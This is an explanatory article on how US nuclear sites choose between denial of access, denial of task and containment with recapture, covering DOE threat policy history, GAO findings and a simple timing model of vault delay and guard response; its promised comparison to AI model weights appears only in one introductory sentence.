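# Denial of Access and Denial of Task: How Nuclear Sites Stop Theft and Sabotage, and What Carries Over to AI Model Weights

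## What is the difference between denying access and denying the task?

Nuclear security protects nuclear weapons, the materials used to make them and the plants that handle both from hostile actors. International guidance, such as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA)'s *Evaluation of Physical Protection Systems at Nuclear Facilities*, covers theft, which it calls "unauthorized removal", and sabotage.

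Armed guards can aim for either denial of access or denial of task against such attacks. Denial of access means defeating the attackers before they reach the target. Denial of task means accepting that they may reach it, but stopping them before they finish what they came to do. A bank denies access if it stops robbers at the street door, and denies the task if its safe holds until the police come. The terms come from nuclear sites, but companies that guard AI model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model, face a version of the same choice.

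### What the guards protect, and from whom

More exactly, it comes from the US Department of Energy, which is responsible for building and maintaining American nuclear weapons and hires contractors to run its sites. Auditors from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which examines federal agencies for Congress, visited nine of those sites after the September 2001 attacks. GAO's public report on that work, *Nuclear Security* (2004), has the main terms in one place.

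Special nuclear material means plutonium and enriched uranium, which are used to make nuclear explosives. The department sorts it by quantity and form and gives the most protection to Category I, which covers assembled weapons and test devices, purer products such as major weapon components and recastable metal, and high-grade compounds and solutions, all in specified quantities. GAO listed four dangers from this material. Attackers might set off a complete weapon at or near full power, build an improvised nuclear device, steal material for an illegal weapon elsewhere, or scatter radioactive material by sabotage.

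An improvised nuclear device is a crude nuclear explosive that attackers might assemble, possibly inside the facility. Attackers who are willing to die there do not need to carry anything out, so a defence focused on the exits would not stop them. The government withholds the details even from many of its own security staff. GAO found that some of the department's cleanup sites had received no information on whether they had this problem.

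The design basis threat is a largely classified description of the attackers that a site must be able to defeat. The 2003 edition assumed well-armed terrorists, trained in small-unit tactics, who would attack without warning and were ready to die. Planners also routinely assume that an insider, someone with authorized access, helps the attackers. The claim that a site "denies access" therefore applies only to attackers no stronger than those in the document.

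The site's armed guards, called the protective force, must defeat the attackers. The Department of Energy's *Protective Force Assessment Guide* (2016) gives their basic mission as protection against theft, sabotage and other hostile acts. They spend much of their day checking badges, doors and alarms, but they also have automatic weapons, night-vision equipment and body armour. A federal regulation, reproduced on the legal website FindLaw, allows them to use deadly force when it reasonably appears necessary to prevent the theft, sabotage or "unauthorized control" of special nuclear material in Category II quantities (one class below the top) or greater. Department officials told GAO that they expected any attack to be short and violent, and to end before outside help could arrive, so the guards would have to defeat it alone.

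### Detection, delay and response

Sites cannot surround every vault with guards, so they rely on a sequence of functions, which the IAEA's *Handbook on the Design of Physical Protection Systems* lists as deterrence, detection, delay and response. Deterrence is meant to prevent an attack from starting. Once an attack begins, a sensor trips and a person checks whether the alarm is real. Fences, walls and doors then slow the attackers while the guards move into position and fight.

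Detection has to come before delay, because a wall gives the guards no extra time if attackers get through it unnoticed. But within limits, a site can make up for weakness in one function with strength in another. The Department of Energy's *Protection Program Defensive Planning For Fixed Facilities* (2012) advises planners whose detection is poor to add delay, shorten the response time, or both.

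Trainers at the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the department that looks after the weapons, reduce the fight to a short formula. In the National Nuclear Security Administration's *Response Forces and Protective Strategy* (2025), a set of slides on protecting research reactors, they write:

P(effective) = P(interruption) × P(neutralization)

Interruption means that the guards arrive in time to interrupt the attackers. Neutralization means that they then defeat the attackers. With invented numbers, guards who arrive in time in 90 percent of attacks and win 80 percent of the resulting fights protect the target in 72 percent of attacks (0.9 × 0.8). The formula doesn't define "in time." A guard who reaches the vault one minute after the attackers is too late to deny access but may be early enough to deny the task. Someone has to choose the deadline before anyone can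 calculate the probability of interruption.

### The three objectives

GAO described three objectives that the department's protective systems pursue, depending on the material and on what attackers probably want with it.

Denial of access requires guards to engage and defeat attackers before they get what GAO called "hands-on access" to the weapon or material. GAO said this strategy may be needed if, for example, the attackers' goal is to create an improvised nuclear device.

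Denial of task requires guards to stop attackers before they complete a specific act. GAO's example was stealing a nuclear weapon or a nuclear test device.

Containment with recapture applies when attackers probably want to steal nuclear material rather than a finished weapon. Guards must keep them from escaping the facility and retake the material as soon as possible. GAO added that retaking the material requires special response teams with their own training and equipment.

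| Objective | What attackers may achieve before the defence has failed | What counts as failure |
|---|---|---|
| Denial of access | Cross the fence, enter the building | They lay hands on the weapon or material |
| Denial of task | Reach the target, handle it, begin work on it | They complete the act, such as stealing a weapon |
| Containment with recapture | Take material and move it around inside the facility | They get away with the material |

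The 2012 Department of Energy standard defines a containment mission a little more broadly, as keeping an adversary or the material from leaving "a particular space, structure, or facility". So a site could draw the line that attackers must not cross around a single building instead of at the outer fence.

### One attack on one vault

Suppose a building inside a guarded perimeter has one vault, and the vault holds a heavy locked container. For now, the container could hold either a weapon or a quantity of metal.

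The attackers cross the perimeter. A sensor trips, an operator confirms the attack on camera, and the guards start to move. At this point, the defenders have not failed under any of the three objectives.

They enter the building. All three objectives can still be met, but a site committed to denial of access has almost no time left, and guards who are not yet in position may not get another chance.

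For practical purposes, denial of access means stopping attackers before they get through the vault door. Under a literal reading of GAO's definition, the guards would have until the attackers touch the container, or perhaps its contents, but a prudent planner would not count on that margin. When National Nuclear Security Administration trainers explain how to stop sabotage, they place the response force where it can keep attackers out of the target area altogether.

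Now the attackers are at the container. Denial of access has failed on almost any reading, but denial of task has not, because the container is still closed. How long it stays closed depends on the dwell time, the time they must spend at the target to complete their task. If they mean to set off a weapon where it stands, or to assemble an improvised nuclear device in the vault, they can complete their task in this room, so the defenders must stop them before they pick anything up to leave.

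Thieves have to carry the weapon or the metal out of the vault and then out of the building. GAO's definition leaves unclear which step completes the theft. A strict site might consider the theft complete once the weapon leaves the vault. The NNSA slides give a measure, labeled notional, under which thieves have succeeded when the material is outside the protected area, the guarded zone around the buildings.

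Escape is the last stage, and containment with recapture must succeed before it. Until the attackers escape, they can hold the material without the defence having failed, provided that the guards block the way out and then take the material back. After an escape, the guards have to search for material that could be anywhere.

If a site counts a theft as complete only when the material crosses the boundary, denial of task and containment with recapture have the same deadline. They then differ mostly in what the guards prepare for. Under containment with recapture, guards plan from the start for attackers who already hold the material, and they train to retake it.

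### The point of loss

All three deadlines are meant to stop an attack before the point of loss, which is the step after which the defender can no longer prevent the harm. That point depends on the harm, so one vault can need different objectives for different contents.

If attackers could use the metal in a vault only after long work in their own workshop, they do little harm by touching it, and guards can still recover it after they carry it down the corridor. The point of loss is somewhere beyond the fence, so guards can prevent the loss by containing the attackers and recapturing the metal. If attackers want to take away a complete weapon, the loss comes with the theft. But if they could set off a nuclear explosion on the spot with what is in the vault, the point of loss may come very soon after they reach it. Nobody outside the vault can be sure how soon, and denial of access removes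 the need to guess.

Danielle Brian of the Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group, described this reasoning to Congress. According to *Testimony of POGO's Danielle Brian before House Government Reform Subcommittee*, theft used to be the greater worry, so it was acceptable to let a terrorist into a facility as long as he could not leave. A suicidal terrorist with an improvised nuclear device does not want to leave. Even if the fence and guards stayed the same, the defenders would now lose when he reached the vault rather than when he got out through the exit.

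The deadline and the point of loss differ slightly. Police may find stolen metal a week after an escape, before anyone has made it into a weapon, so the harm may still be preventable after the thieves cross the boundary. Sites still treat the escape as a failure because the outcome no longer depends on them once the thieves are outside.

The latest deadline that the harm allows is not always the best one for the defender. A later deadline gives the guards more time to arrive, which raises the probability of interruption, but it can also lower the probability that they win. The 2012 Department of Energy standard rests on the idea that a given number of guards can defeat more attackers when they fight from well-prepared positions that the attackers must approach. Guards who arrive after the attackers have taken the vault may have to approach the attackers instead. This is an inference from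 the general principle, and the numbers for any real site are secret.

### Fallbacks, and the trouble with the word "denial"

A site can combine these objectives by planning to defeat attackers outside the vault, with denial of task as a fallback if they get in and recapture as a fallback if they get out of the vault with something. The National Nuclear Security Administration's *Physical Security Systems*, an archived web page, describes this kind of arrangement, in which a "denial" strategy is backed by "recapture and recovery" strategies that keep an adversary from escaping with the material. The 2025 training slides also pair a primary strategy with a secondary one. If containment of a thief fails, the guards and outside agencies switch to locating and recovering the material. If saboteurs complete their act, the goal becomes to minimize and mitigate the damage.

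A fallback is useful only if it can work before the harm occurs. Recapture is a reasonable fallback against thieves. But if people are assembling a nuclear explosive in the vault, recapture helps only if the guards retake the room before the device is finished, which is a form of denial of task.

The NNSA page's unqualified "denial" is ambiguous, because officials have used the word for both denial of access and denial of task. The Department of Energy's *CRD for Physical Protection of Safeguards and Security* (1997), a draft manual for contractors, prescribed a "denial strategy" against both the theft of Category I material and the assembly of an improvised nuclear device on site. It did not state whether guards had to stop attackers before they touched the material or only before they finished. When the Secretary of Energy ordered every site to plan for "denial" in October 2001, GAO found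 that some sites took it to mean keeping attackers away from the material, while others had plans to interrupt attackers who had already reached it. Brian used the word in a third, stricter sense, that terrorists must not enter the facility at all. The department's 2003 threat policy defined denial of access and denial of task separately, and the 2012 standard keeps that distinction.

People still sometimes treat the two as the same. One of the 2025 slides gives the primary strategy against sabotage as "Denial of access (denial-of-task)". Another slide in the set is more exact and counts saboteurs as successful when they have reached the target area and have the equipment and time to complete the act. By that measure, attackers in the reactor hall have not yet succeeded if they need ten more minutes and the guards are one minute away.

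## Which targets call for which strategy, and who decided?

The strategy a target needs depends on its point of loss. Guards have the least time to stop an on-site nuclear explosion and the most time to stop a theft of material.

In May 2003, the Department of Energy used a new edition of its design basis threat to assign a strategy to each kind of attack. The document is classified, but GAO's auditors read it and published an outline.

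| What attackers probably want | Strategy under the 2003 policy |
|---|---|
| To steal a nuclear weapon or test device | Denial of task |
| To steal special nuclear material | Containment with recapture |
| To cause a nuclear explosion on site with an improvised device | Denial of access or denial of task |
| To spread radioactive, chemical or biological material by sabotage | A strategy specific to the facility |

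The policy allowed two strategies against an explosion on site, and GAO's outline does not specify how a site would choose between them. A site that chose denial of task would need a reliable estimate of how long attackers would take to finish a device, which depends on their skill and the material.

The Secretary of Energy had to decide which sites had the potential for an improvised nuclear device. A team of weapon designers and security specialists studied each site and briefed senior officials in March 2004, but the Secretary had not yet designated any site when GAO reported in April. The decision mattered most at the cleanup sites, which formally planned for containment with recapture. Nobody had explored their potential for an improvised device before the team did, so guards there were preparing to stop thieves from leaving without knowing whether attackers could build a device on site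 instead.

Sabotage was a newer concern. In 1998 the department's Office of Security judged that terrorists would not be attracted to scattering radioactive material if sites met the baseline security rules. After 2003, places such as waste stores and science laboratories needed a strategy against sabotage.

### The 2001 order to "deny"

Before 2003, sites followed less precise guidance. According to GAO's summary, the department's Manual 5632.1C-1 called for a denial strategy wherever unauthorized access posed an unacceptable risk. The strategy was meant to prevent attackers from getting a chance to detonate or disperse nuclear material, or to assemble a device on site.

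The Department of Energy's 1997 draft manual for contractors arranged the strategies as a range from denial through containment to recapture and pursuit. Containment was for smaller quantities that thieves could combine into a Category I amount, a process the department calls "roll-up". Recapture and pursuit followed only if denial or containment failed.

The 2003 policy was less strict about theft than the draft from six years earlier. For a thief seeking a Category I quantity of metal, the draft called for denial, while the 2003 policy called for containment with recapture. The metal was no less dangerous in 2003, so the choice of strategy reflects a judgment about attackers and costs as well as the properties of the material.

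Between the two, the Secretary of Energy issued a classified directive on 3 October 2001, three weeks after the September 11 attacks. It ordered every site to plan and carry out a move to a denial strategy, and to test more often whether the strategy worked. Sites interpreted "denial" differently, partly because the department's guidance had varied over the years. Some NNSA sites already practised denial of access and had little to change, while most cleanup sites relied on containment and had to change the most.

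Some sites without a denial strategy told GAO that carrying out the directive completely, which meant moving to full denial of access, would cost them from about $30 million to $200 million. GAO did not break down the sites' estimates, so it isn't possible to tell how much was for buildings and how much for guards. For comparison, NNSA and the cleanup office together expected to spend nearly $900 million on physical security at all their sites in fiscal year 2004.

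The directive also imposed a testing burden. A security official at one NNSA site estimated that it would require as many as 30 full-scale exercises a year, with guards fighting a mock attack in each. The department's normal policy, according to a later GAO report, required at least one a year at sites with Category I material.

The guards were also short of time. The department had raised its general security level after September 11, which cost each site an unplanned $18,000 to nearly $200,000 a week, mostly for overtime. The department's Inspector General found that the overtime was tiring the guards and cutting into their training. Sites generally did not run the extra tests and never finished implementing the directive. The 2003 policy replaced the directive with rules on when to use each strategy.

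### How many attackers to plan for

The strategy sets the deadline by which guards must win, and the design basis threat sets how many attackers they must be able to beat. Guards prepared to deny access to a handful of attackers may therefore protect a vault less well than guards prepared to contain a much larger force.

The 1999 edition required every Category I site to prepare for the same small number of terrorists. The 2003 edition introduced what the department called a graded threat approach. Sites with complete weapons or test devices had to prepare for a substantially larger group, because the department judged those targets more attractive to terrorists. Other Category I sites had to prepare for a smaller group, though still larger than in 1999.

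The intelligence agencies had made their own estimate in a classified January 2003 assessment, the Postulated Threat. They expected a small to medium-sized group of attackers, and thought a larger one possible if an important goal required it. The department's number for weapon sites was near the lower end of that estimate. Its number for the other Category I sites was well below the estimate, at roughly the level it had used in the early 1980s.

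The department's Office of Independent Oversight and Performance Assurance, which inspects the sites, objected. Its officials told GAO that a site where attackers could build an improvised device should meet the same requirements as a site with weapons, because the worst outcome at both is a nuclear detonation. Other officials, including one at the Department of Defense, opposed the graded approach altogether because they thought the assumed number of attackers should not vary with the target.

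The Office of Security, which wrote the policy, gave three reasons for using lower numbers than the intelligence agencies. GAO checked each of them:

- Officials believed that the Postulated Threat covered only completed weapons and test devices. GAO found that both the 1998 and the 2003 editions applied to special nuclear material as well, with no distinction between the two.
- They believed that its higher numbers described the worst case anywhere in the world over ten years, while the department was planning for five years at sites inside the United States, where terrorists would find it harder to operate. GAO replied that the 1998 edition had separated foreign from domestic threats, but that the 2003 edition, written after September 11, had not.
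- They regarded the Postulated Threat as a reference guide that they did not have to follow rigidly. GAO accepted that the assessment was not meant to dictate security requirements on its own, but noted that the department had traditionally built its policy on it and had copied its number exactly in 1999.

If GAO is right about the text, the first reason was a misreading. The third explains why the department was free to choose another number, but it doesn't justify the number it chose. The point about operating inside the United States has more substance, but it applies equally to weapon sites, which are also in the country and got the larger number. The remaining reason is the department's judgment that terrorists would rather steal a finished weapon than build a device in a vault. If sound, that judgment could justify different numbers. The oversight office answered, in effect, that a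 nuclear detonation is too serious for a site to accept weaker protection based on a guess about what terrorists prefer.

Officials at all levels told GAO that concern over resources also played a large role in setting the numbers, and some called the policy the "funding basis threat", meaning the largest threat the department could afford to meet. GAO agreed with the oversight office on the main point. It was not persuaded that an improvised device differed enough from a complete weapon in its potential to kill many people or cause panic to justify planning for fewer attackers, and it recommended that the department reexamine the approach.

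### The case for denial of access, and the bill

In *Testimony of Danielle Brian, POGO's Executive Director on Inadequate Security*, Brian argued for denial of access at sites where terrorists could make an improvised nuclear device. She told Congress that with certain kinds of material, terrorists who got into a facility could cause a sizeable nuclear detonation within minutes. If so, denial of task offers little protection, because guards would have only those minutes to organize and win an assault on the vault.

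Her main example was a mock attack in October 2000 on Technical Area 18 at Los Alamos National Laboratory, which held tons of special nuclear material. The mock terrorists got inside, and the guards could not get them out. By her account, they stayed long enough to have caused a detonation. The exercise shows the weakness of relying on a counterattack, since the guards had a chance to retake the building and failed. But one exercise can't show how often guards would fail, and the public can't check whether the attackers had enough time.

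Brian credited General John Gordon, then the head of NNSA, with ordering the change from containing terrorists to denying them access. She called it a very important step "if DOE can actually implement it". This may be the same change that the Secretary's directive made, though she did not mention the directive.

The objection to denial of access is its cost. Every building that holds the material needs enough guards close by, at all hours, to defeat attackers before they reach the vault. The sites' estimates of up to $200 million reflect that. Money and guard time spent this way also can't go to other defences. One NNSA site had already put off buying weapons its guards could use against armoured vehicles, because higher security levels after September 11 had used up the money.

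Brian wanted the department to work out the realistic threat first and then size its defence to meet it, rather than choose a threat to fit its budget. But she also thought the department was wasting much of the $1 billion or more it spent on security each year by guarding material at sites that did not need the material. She proposed moving it to fewer places, preferably underground. She quoted a May 2003 memorandum in which Under Secretary Robert Card told sites to look for ways to reduce the number of targets before adding guards or technology.

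Consolidation makes denial of access more affordable because there are fewer vaults to defend, but it is slow and has its own costs. In 2000 the Secretary of Energy ordered the material removed from Technical Area 18 by 2003, and Brian testified that not one gram had moved. GAO found that the department's estimates for meeting the new threat left out the costs of closing buildings and transporting material because those costs fell on other budgets.

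### Revisions after 2003

The department agreed to reexamine the 2003 policy and issued a tougher one in October 2004, after GAO's report, criticism from Congress and a new review of intelligence. According to GAO, the new policy significantly increased the number of attackers that sites had to plan for and required stronger protection strategies. Sites had until October 2008 to comply.

Security officials at the five Category I sites outside NNSA estimated that the sites might together need another $384 million to $584 million over several years. The department had requested just over $300 million for security at those sites for fiscal year 2006, so the additional cost equaled between one and two years of their security budget. To meet the deadline, the sites relied heavily on Brian's remedy of consolidating or eliminating material. GAO doubted they would finish in time because the department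 had no overall plan to make its offices cooperate.

On 12 August 2008, about two months before the deadline, the Department of Energy issued a new threat policy under a different name, the Graded Security Protection Policy. The department's *Protection Program Operations* (2016) still directed sites to base their protection on it, together with local threat guidance. By 2025 the department had gone back to the old name, and its current threat order is called the Design Basis Threat.

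### Local strategies under Order 470.7

The Department of Energy's *Safeguards and Security Program* (Order 470.7), approved on 5 August 2026, replaces eight earlier security orders. It is meant to move from "prescriptive, one-size-fits-all methods" to strategies that each site adapts to its own risks. Contractors now develop their physical protection strategies locally, along with their rules for barriers, vaults and exit screening. They write these into a site security plan, which a designated federal security official must approve.

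The order does not use the terms denial of access, denial of task or containment with recapture. Its closest wording is in the rule on roll-up, which applies when attackers "could move material to a single location and complete adversarial tasks". The order requires contractors to prevent the unauthorized removal of special nuclear material, but it does not set the point by which guards must have stopped an attack.

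The department may still use the three strategies. For NNSA, which runs the weapon sites, the order keeps the design basis threat as the baseline for planning. That document is classified and may still assign a strategy to each kind of target. The order also leaves the security requirements in existing contracts in force until someone formally changes them, so practice at the sites may change slowly.

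The larger change is outside NNSA, where each part of the department must now develop its own description of the attackers, including their numbers, equipment and tactics, from site-specific threat results that the federal security official has approved. It must also set its own thresholds for accepting risk. In 2003 the oversight office complained that headquarters assumed too few attackers at some sites where an improvised nuclear device was possible. Under the new order, these sites have no common number to meet. A site could assume more attackers than headquarters would have, but it would also have to pay for the guards.

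Some central control remains. Only federal officials can accept a security risk, the department's security office and its lawyers review the plans, and contractors who violate an approved plan can face civil penalties. The Department of Energy's *Office of Nuclear Energy Safeguards and Security* (2025), an earlier order with similar wording that covered only one office, let a plan take effect automatically if nobody objected within five business days. Order 470.7 has no such rule. But the earlier order required the federal official to consult a department committee on material risk before deciding whether thieves could gather small quantities into a larger one. Under the new order, the official decides whether consulting the committee is necessary.

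Critics had already attacked this approach when the department used it in orders for experimental reactors. NPR's *The Trump administration has secretly rewritten nuclear safety rules* (2026) revealed in January that the department had shared the new orders with reactor companies without publishing them, and had cut more than 750 pages, about two-thirds of the originals. Christopher Hanson, a former chairman of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, objected to relaxing the standards in secret. Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists said that officials were "taking a wrecking ball" to the safety and security oversight system. The department replied that removing unnecessary regulations would help innovation without jeopardizing safety.

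The department published the reactor orders the following month. NPR's *Secretly rewritten nuclear safety rules are made public* (2026) found the cuts included hundreds of pages of requirements for training guards and securing nuclear material. Both reports came out months before Order 470.7 and concern reactors rather than weapon sites, so they are only indirect evidence about the new order. The department made a similar case for its wider overhaul of directives in August 2026, saying that sites would be able to work faster without compromising established safety and security protocols, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOE Updates National Lab Operating Directives*.

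A short rule that requires a result can be stricter than a long list of instructions if someone tests the result. Order 470.7, as written, is weak on testing. It requires contractors to "test or assess" the essential work of their guards in the way their own approved plans describe, and it sets no minimum number of mock attacks.

### The Defense Department's stricter line

The Department of Defense guards finished weapons in military custody. Its *Nuclear Weapon Security Manual* (2016), public in redacted form, requires a security system that stops intruders before they gain unauthorized access to a weapon. In Department of Energy terms, this is denial of access. The Department of Energy's own 2003 policy required only denial of task against weapon theft.

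The manual's list of objectives suggests a reason for the difference. Besides theft, the military wants to prevent damage, sabotage and unauthorized detonation, and to keep the weapons available to the President. Guards who let attackers reach a weapon might still stop them from taking it, but could not be sure of preventing damage to it. This is an inference, because the censors removed part of the section headed "Denial Concept", and the energy policy is also secret.

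"Denial" has a broader meaning in the manual than in the energy policy. It covers the layers of obstacles that slow attackers and hold them in place until guards defeat them, and "denial systems" can have incapacitating or lethal effects. The manual also uses "task time" for the time attackers need to get to the weapon, whereas dwell time begins once they have reached it. Each site must also have plans to recapture or recover a seized weapon in case denial fails.

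The Department of Defense leaves less to local choice than Order 470.7 does. It calls its criteria "absolute minimums", which commanders may exceed. A site that cannot meet one must request a deviation and compensate with other measures. For example, crews sometimes have to keep a weapon temporarily in an above-ground maintenance building, which normally lacks features to deny access. The commander must then provide effective substitutes and state in writing the policy on accepting the additional risk.

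## How do vaults and heavy containers buy time after attackers arrive?

Denial of task gives guards a later deadline than denial of access, but only if the attackers have slow work to do once they reach the target. The extra time depends on the dwell time, which is how long the attackers must spend at the target to complete their task. A thick wall, a locked container or a very heavy load can lengthen the dwell time.

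### Two timing conditions

Four quantities, all in minutes, are enough to compare the strategies:

- A is the time from the alarm until the attackers reach the target.
- W is the dwell time.
- R is the time from the alarm until the guards engage the attackers.
- N is the time the guards then need to win.

Denial of access succeeds if R + N < A.

Denial of task succeeds if R + N < A + W.

The left side, R + N, is when the guards have won. It is the same under both strategies, but the deadlines differ by W.

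Suppose, with invented numbers, that attackers reach a container 6 minutes after the alarm (A = 6) and need 15 minutes to open it and remove the contents (W = 15). The guards engage them 9 minutes after the alarm (R = 9) and take 4 minutes to win (N = 4), so the fight ends at minute 13. Denial of access fails by 7 minutes because the attackers reached the container at minute 6. Denial of task still succeeds, with 8 minutes to spare, because the attackers would need until minute 21 to remove the contents.

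Now suppose the attackers need only 3 minutes at the container, for example to damage it. They finish at minute 9, just as the guards arrive and 4 minutes before the guards win. Denial of task fails too, even though the container and the guards are the same. The dwell time of a vault or container therefore depends on what the attackers are trying to do.

The Department of Energy's 1997 draft manual for contractors had a similar rule for the areas around its most sensitive material. Guards had to respond in less time than the delay a site could demonstrate between the alarm and the moment when intruders "could complete adverse actions", or R < A + W in the symbols above. This is a denial-of-task deadline, although the same draft called for a "denial strategy" for Category I material.

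The draft rule leaves out the time guards need to win the fight. If the attackers needed 5 minutes at the container, they would finish at minute 11. Guards who arrived at minute 9 would satisfy the rule but would not win until minute 13.

### When the dwell time is uncertain

Planners can't know W in advance because it depends on the attackers' skill, equipment and luck, but they can treat it as random. In the example, the guards need W to be more than 7 minutes (R + N − A = 9 + 4 − 6). If W follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a mean of 15 minutes and a standard deviation of 5, then 7 minutes is 1.6 standard deviations below the mean. The attackers would then finish first in about 5.5 percent of attacks, even though the guards have an average margin of 8 minutes.

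Small changes to the example have large effects:

| Change to the example | Dwell time the guards need | Chance that the actual dwell time is shorter |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 7 minutes | 5.5% |
| Guards engage 5 minutes sooner | 2 minutes | 0.5% |
| The fight lasts 5 minutes longer | 12 minutes | 27% |
| The first alarm comes when attackers reach the container | 13 minutes | 34% |

Adding 5 minutes to the average dwell time has the same effect on denial of task as getting the guards there 5 minutes sooner. But a faster guard response also improves the chances of denying access, while a stronger container does not.

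The last row shows why *PPS Design* (2025), a set of National Nuclear Security Administration training slides on barriers, lists delay after detection as a principle. If the outer sensors miss the attackers, the fences they have already crossed give the guards no time to respond. The container then has to hold for the guards' entire journey and the fight that follows.

### What the model assumes

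The model's most important assumption is that the guards win, because N is defined only for fights they win. If they win only 80 percent of their fights, the chance of success in the original example falls from 94.5 percent to about 76 percent (0.945 × 0.8). A stronger container could raise that to 80 percent at most, unless it also gave reinforcements time to arrive. Department officials expected attacks to end before outside help came, though a long enough dwell time could change that.

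The model also assumes that the attackers keep working at full speed during the fight. This is cautious but plausible, since some members of a large group could fight while others work. If the guards' arrival stopped the work, W would only have to exceed 3 minutes, and the chance of failure would drop below 1 percent. A site that relies on this effect has to be confident that its guards can reach the people doing the work.

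Other assumptions favour the guards. The calculation holds A, R and N fixed, but all of them vary. If R + N had a standard deviation of 3 minutes, independent of the dwell time, the chance of failure would rise from 5.5 to about 8.5 percent. The times may also be linked, because a well-trained group would probably cross the site faster, work faster and fight longer, which would shorten A and W and lengthen N in the same attack. Rehearsal would also make a short dwell time more likely than the bell curve implies, so a prudent planner would use a figure near the low end of the range.

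### Walls, earth and weight

The Department of Energy's *Physical Protection* (2005), a manual of requirements for its sites, defined a vault largely by how long it delays attackers. A vault was a windowless enclosure whose doors, walls, floor and ceiling resisted forced entry. The walls had to be thick enough to provide the delay required for the contents, and at least as much delay as 8 inches of reinforced concrete. A site could use less concrete if activated barriers, which stay inactive until an attack, provided the rest of the delay.

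The manual also allowed a weaker kind of store called a vault-type room. Its walls had to resist entry and show evidence of it, but did not have to meet the vault's minimum delay. Its sensors had to detect people breaking in or moving around inside. Such a room therefore mainly provides detection, while a vault adds substantial delay.

Whether the vault wall lengthens A or W depends on what counts as the target. If the target is the vault itself, the time attackers spend breaking through the wall is part of W. If the target is the container inside, that time is part of A. The choice doesn't affect denial of task, which depends only on the sum A + W. But it can decide whether a site achieves denial of access, so a site that claims to deny access should specify where access begins.

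A strong door adds little delay if attackers can get in faster another way. If they need 20 minutes to break through the door but only 6 to break through the ceiling, the enclosure delays them for 6 minutes. The 2025 training slides call for "balanced delay", which means that all the possible routes should take a similar amount of time.

Building below ground helps because earth covers most of the structure and leaves fewer surfaces that attackers can reach. Thieves also have to carry a heavy load back up, past guards who know where the exits are. The department probably required underground or below-grade storage for its most attractive material partly for these reasons, though neither the draft nor the 2005 manual explains the rule.

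Thieves who find a locked container in a vault can open it there or take it away and open it later. If the container is too heavy to carry or is fixed to the floor, they have to open it in the vault, which takes longer than carrying it out. The Department of Energy's 2005 manual told planners to consider how easily someone could carry a material, conceal it, and separate it from other substances.

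A heavy container delays theft only if attackers can't bring a vehicle. At sites with Category I material, the manual required barriers on every vehicle route to a target. A site that routinely moves heavy containers also has to control its own lifting equipment. Weight is much less useful against attackers who intend to use the material inside the vault, so the container's lock and walls have to delay them instead.

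GAO reported that after the September 2001 attacks, studies at the department's sites led to less vulnerable ways of storing some special nuclear material, and that one NNSA site bought safes that resist fire and blast. Such a safe could delay a thief and make it harder for a saboteur to scatter the contents. GAO did not report how much delay the safes added.

### Dividing the stock

A site can also divide its stock among many containers. Suppose attackers need the contents of five containers, and each takes 3 minutes to open. One person needs 15 minutes to open them all, but five people with enough tools can open them at the same time and finish in 3. Dividing the stock therefore helps most when the attackers can spare few people to open containers, which is one reason the assumed size of the attacking group matters so much.

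Spreading the containers among several buildings makes it harder for attackers to work on several at once, since they have to split up or move between buildings. But it also gives the guards more places to defend, and it tempts operators to protect each smaller quantity less, on the grounds that no single building holds enough material to be in Category I.

Roll-up rules address the risk that thieves could collect a Category I quantity by stealing Category II quantities from more than one location. The Department of Energy (1988) required sites to analyze this risk. Under the department's 2005 manual, a site where such a theft was credible generally had to protect the smaller quantities at the higher level.

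The Department of Energy's *Physical Protection Program* (2021) added a requirement for sites that had concluded roll-up was not credible because of certain security measures, such as distance and separate locks, which can lengthen an attack. These sites had to keep those measures in place or protect the material at the higher level until a new analysis justified doing otherwise.

### Storage rules by type of material

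The 2005 manual based the type of storage on the quantity of material and its attractiveness, meaning how useful it is for making an explosive. For Category I, attractiveness levels A, B and C correspond to the three groups of material in GAO's report. Its Category I rules were nearly the same as those in the 1997 draft.

| Material | Required storage in the 2005 manual |
|---|---|
| Category I, level A: assembled weapons and test devices | A vault, underground or below grade if the facility dates from after 15 July 1994 |
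| Category I, level B: major weapon components, recastable metal and similar pure products | A vault, or protection stronger than a vault-type room, such as a guard response station at the same place or activated barriers |
| Category I, level C: high-grade compounds and solutions | A vault-type room |
| Category II | A vault or vault-type room inside a protected area |
| Category III | A locked container or room, with an alarm or a guard's check at least every 8 hours |
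| Category IV | A locked area |

The level B rule involves the same tradeoff as the timing conditions. A site could build a vault to slow the attackers, or station guards next to the room to shorten the response time, R. It could also use activated barriers to add delay with less concrete. Any of these could make up the missing minutes in the worked example.

For the smaller quantities in Category III, the department was willing to rely on detection after the fact if a site had no alarm. A patrol that passes every 8 hours is unlikely to interrupt a theft that takes 15 minutes, but it can discover the theft afterwards.

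The vault requirements applied to material in storage. People have to take the material out to work with it, and the vault then no longer delays attackers from reaching it. The 2005 manual required Category I material to stay inside a material access area, a controlled zone within the protected area, with intruder detection whenever nobody was attending it. But the dwell time could still be much shorter during a working day than at night, so a site that calculates W only for a closed vault may overestimate its protection.

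The Department of Energy's 1997 draft set a fixed response time of 15 minutes from the alarm for Top Secret documents in an alarmed vault. For nuclear material, it instead required a site to demonstrate that its guards could respond before intruders finished. This demonstration takes more work, but it can account for a task that takes only 3 minutes, for which a 15-minute response would be too late.

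Later orders changed the system. The Department of Energy's 2021 order grouped assets by protection level and applied a federal standard for building vaults. Since August 2026, under Order 470.7, contractors have written their own vault rules for federal approval. The older rules still show how the department matched storage to material, but they do not describe what every site must do today.

### The costs of delay

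Barriers can reduce the number of guards a site needs. The Department of Energy's 2005 manual called for denial systems at chosen targets partly "to reduce reliance" on retaking material after attackers had seized it. When sites upgraded their security, the manual also required them to compare the lifetime costs of technology, which for a vault include more than the purchase price, and its benefits with those of more staff.

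Vault security also slows daily work. Under the 2005 manual, sites generally had to record who entered or left a vault and when, though security officials could waive repeated log entries for people whose offices were inside. People without the right clearance needed an escort. Sites had to count all their highest-level security locks and keys twice a year and make daily checks of keys not assigned to a particular person. If a missing key was not found within 24 hours, they had to change the lock. GAO also described a common "two person" rule that prevents anyone from having access to special nuclear material alone.

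Inspectors need access as well. The 1997 draft required each store to have procedures for inventories and daily administrative checks. Authorized staff can unlock a container much faster than attackers can force it open, but moving, opening and closing it still takes time. Dividing the stock among ten containers can mean ten times as many openings. Seals that show tampering may spare inspectors some of this work. Without seals, a site might choose fewer containers to keep its inventories manageable.

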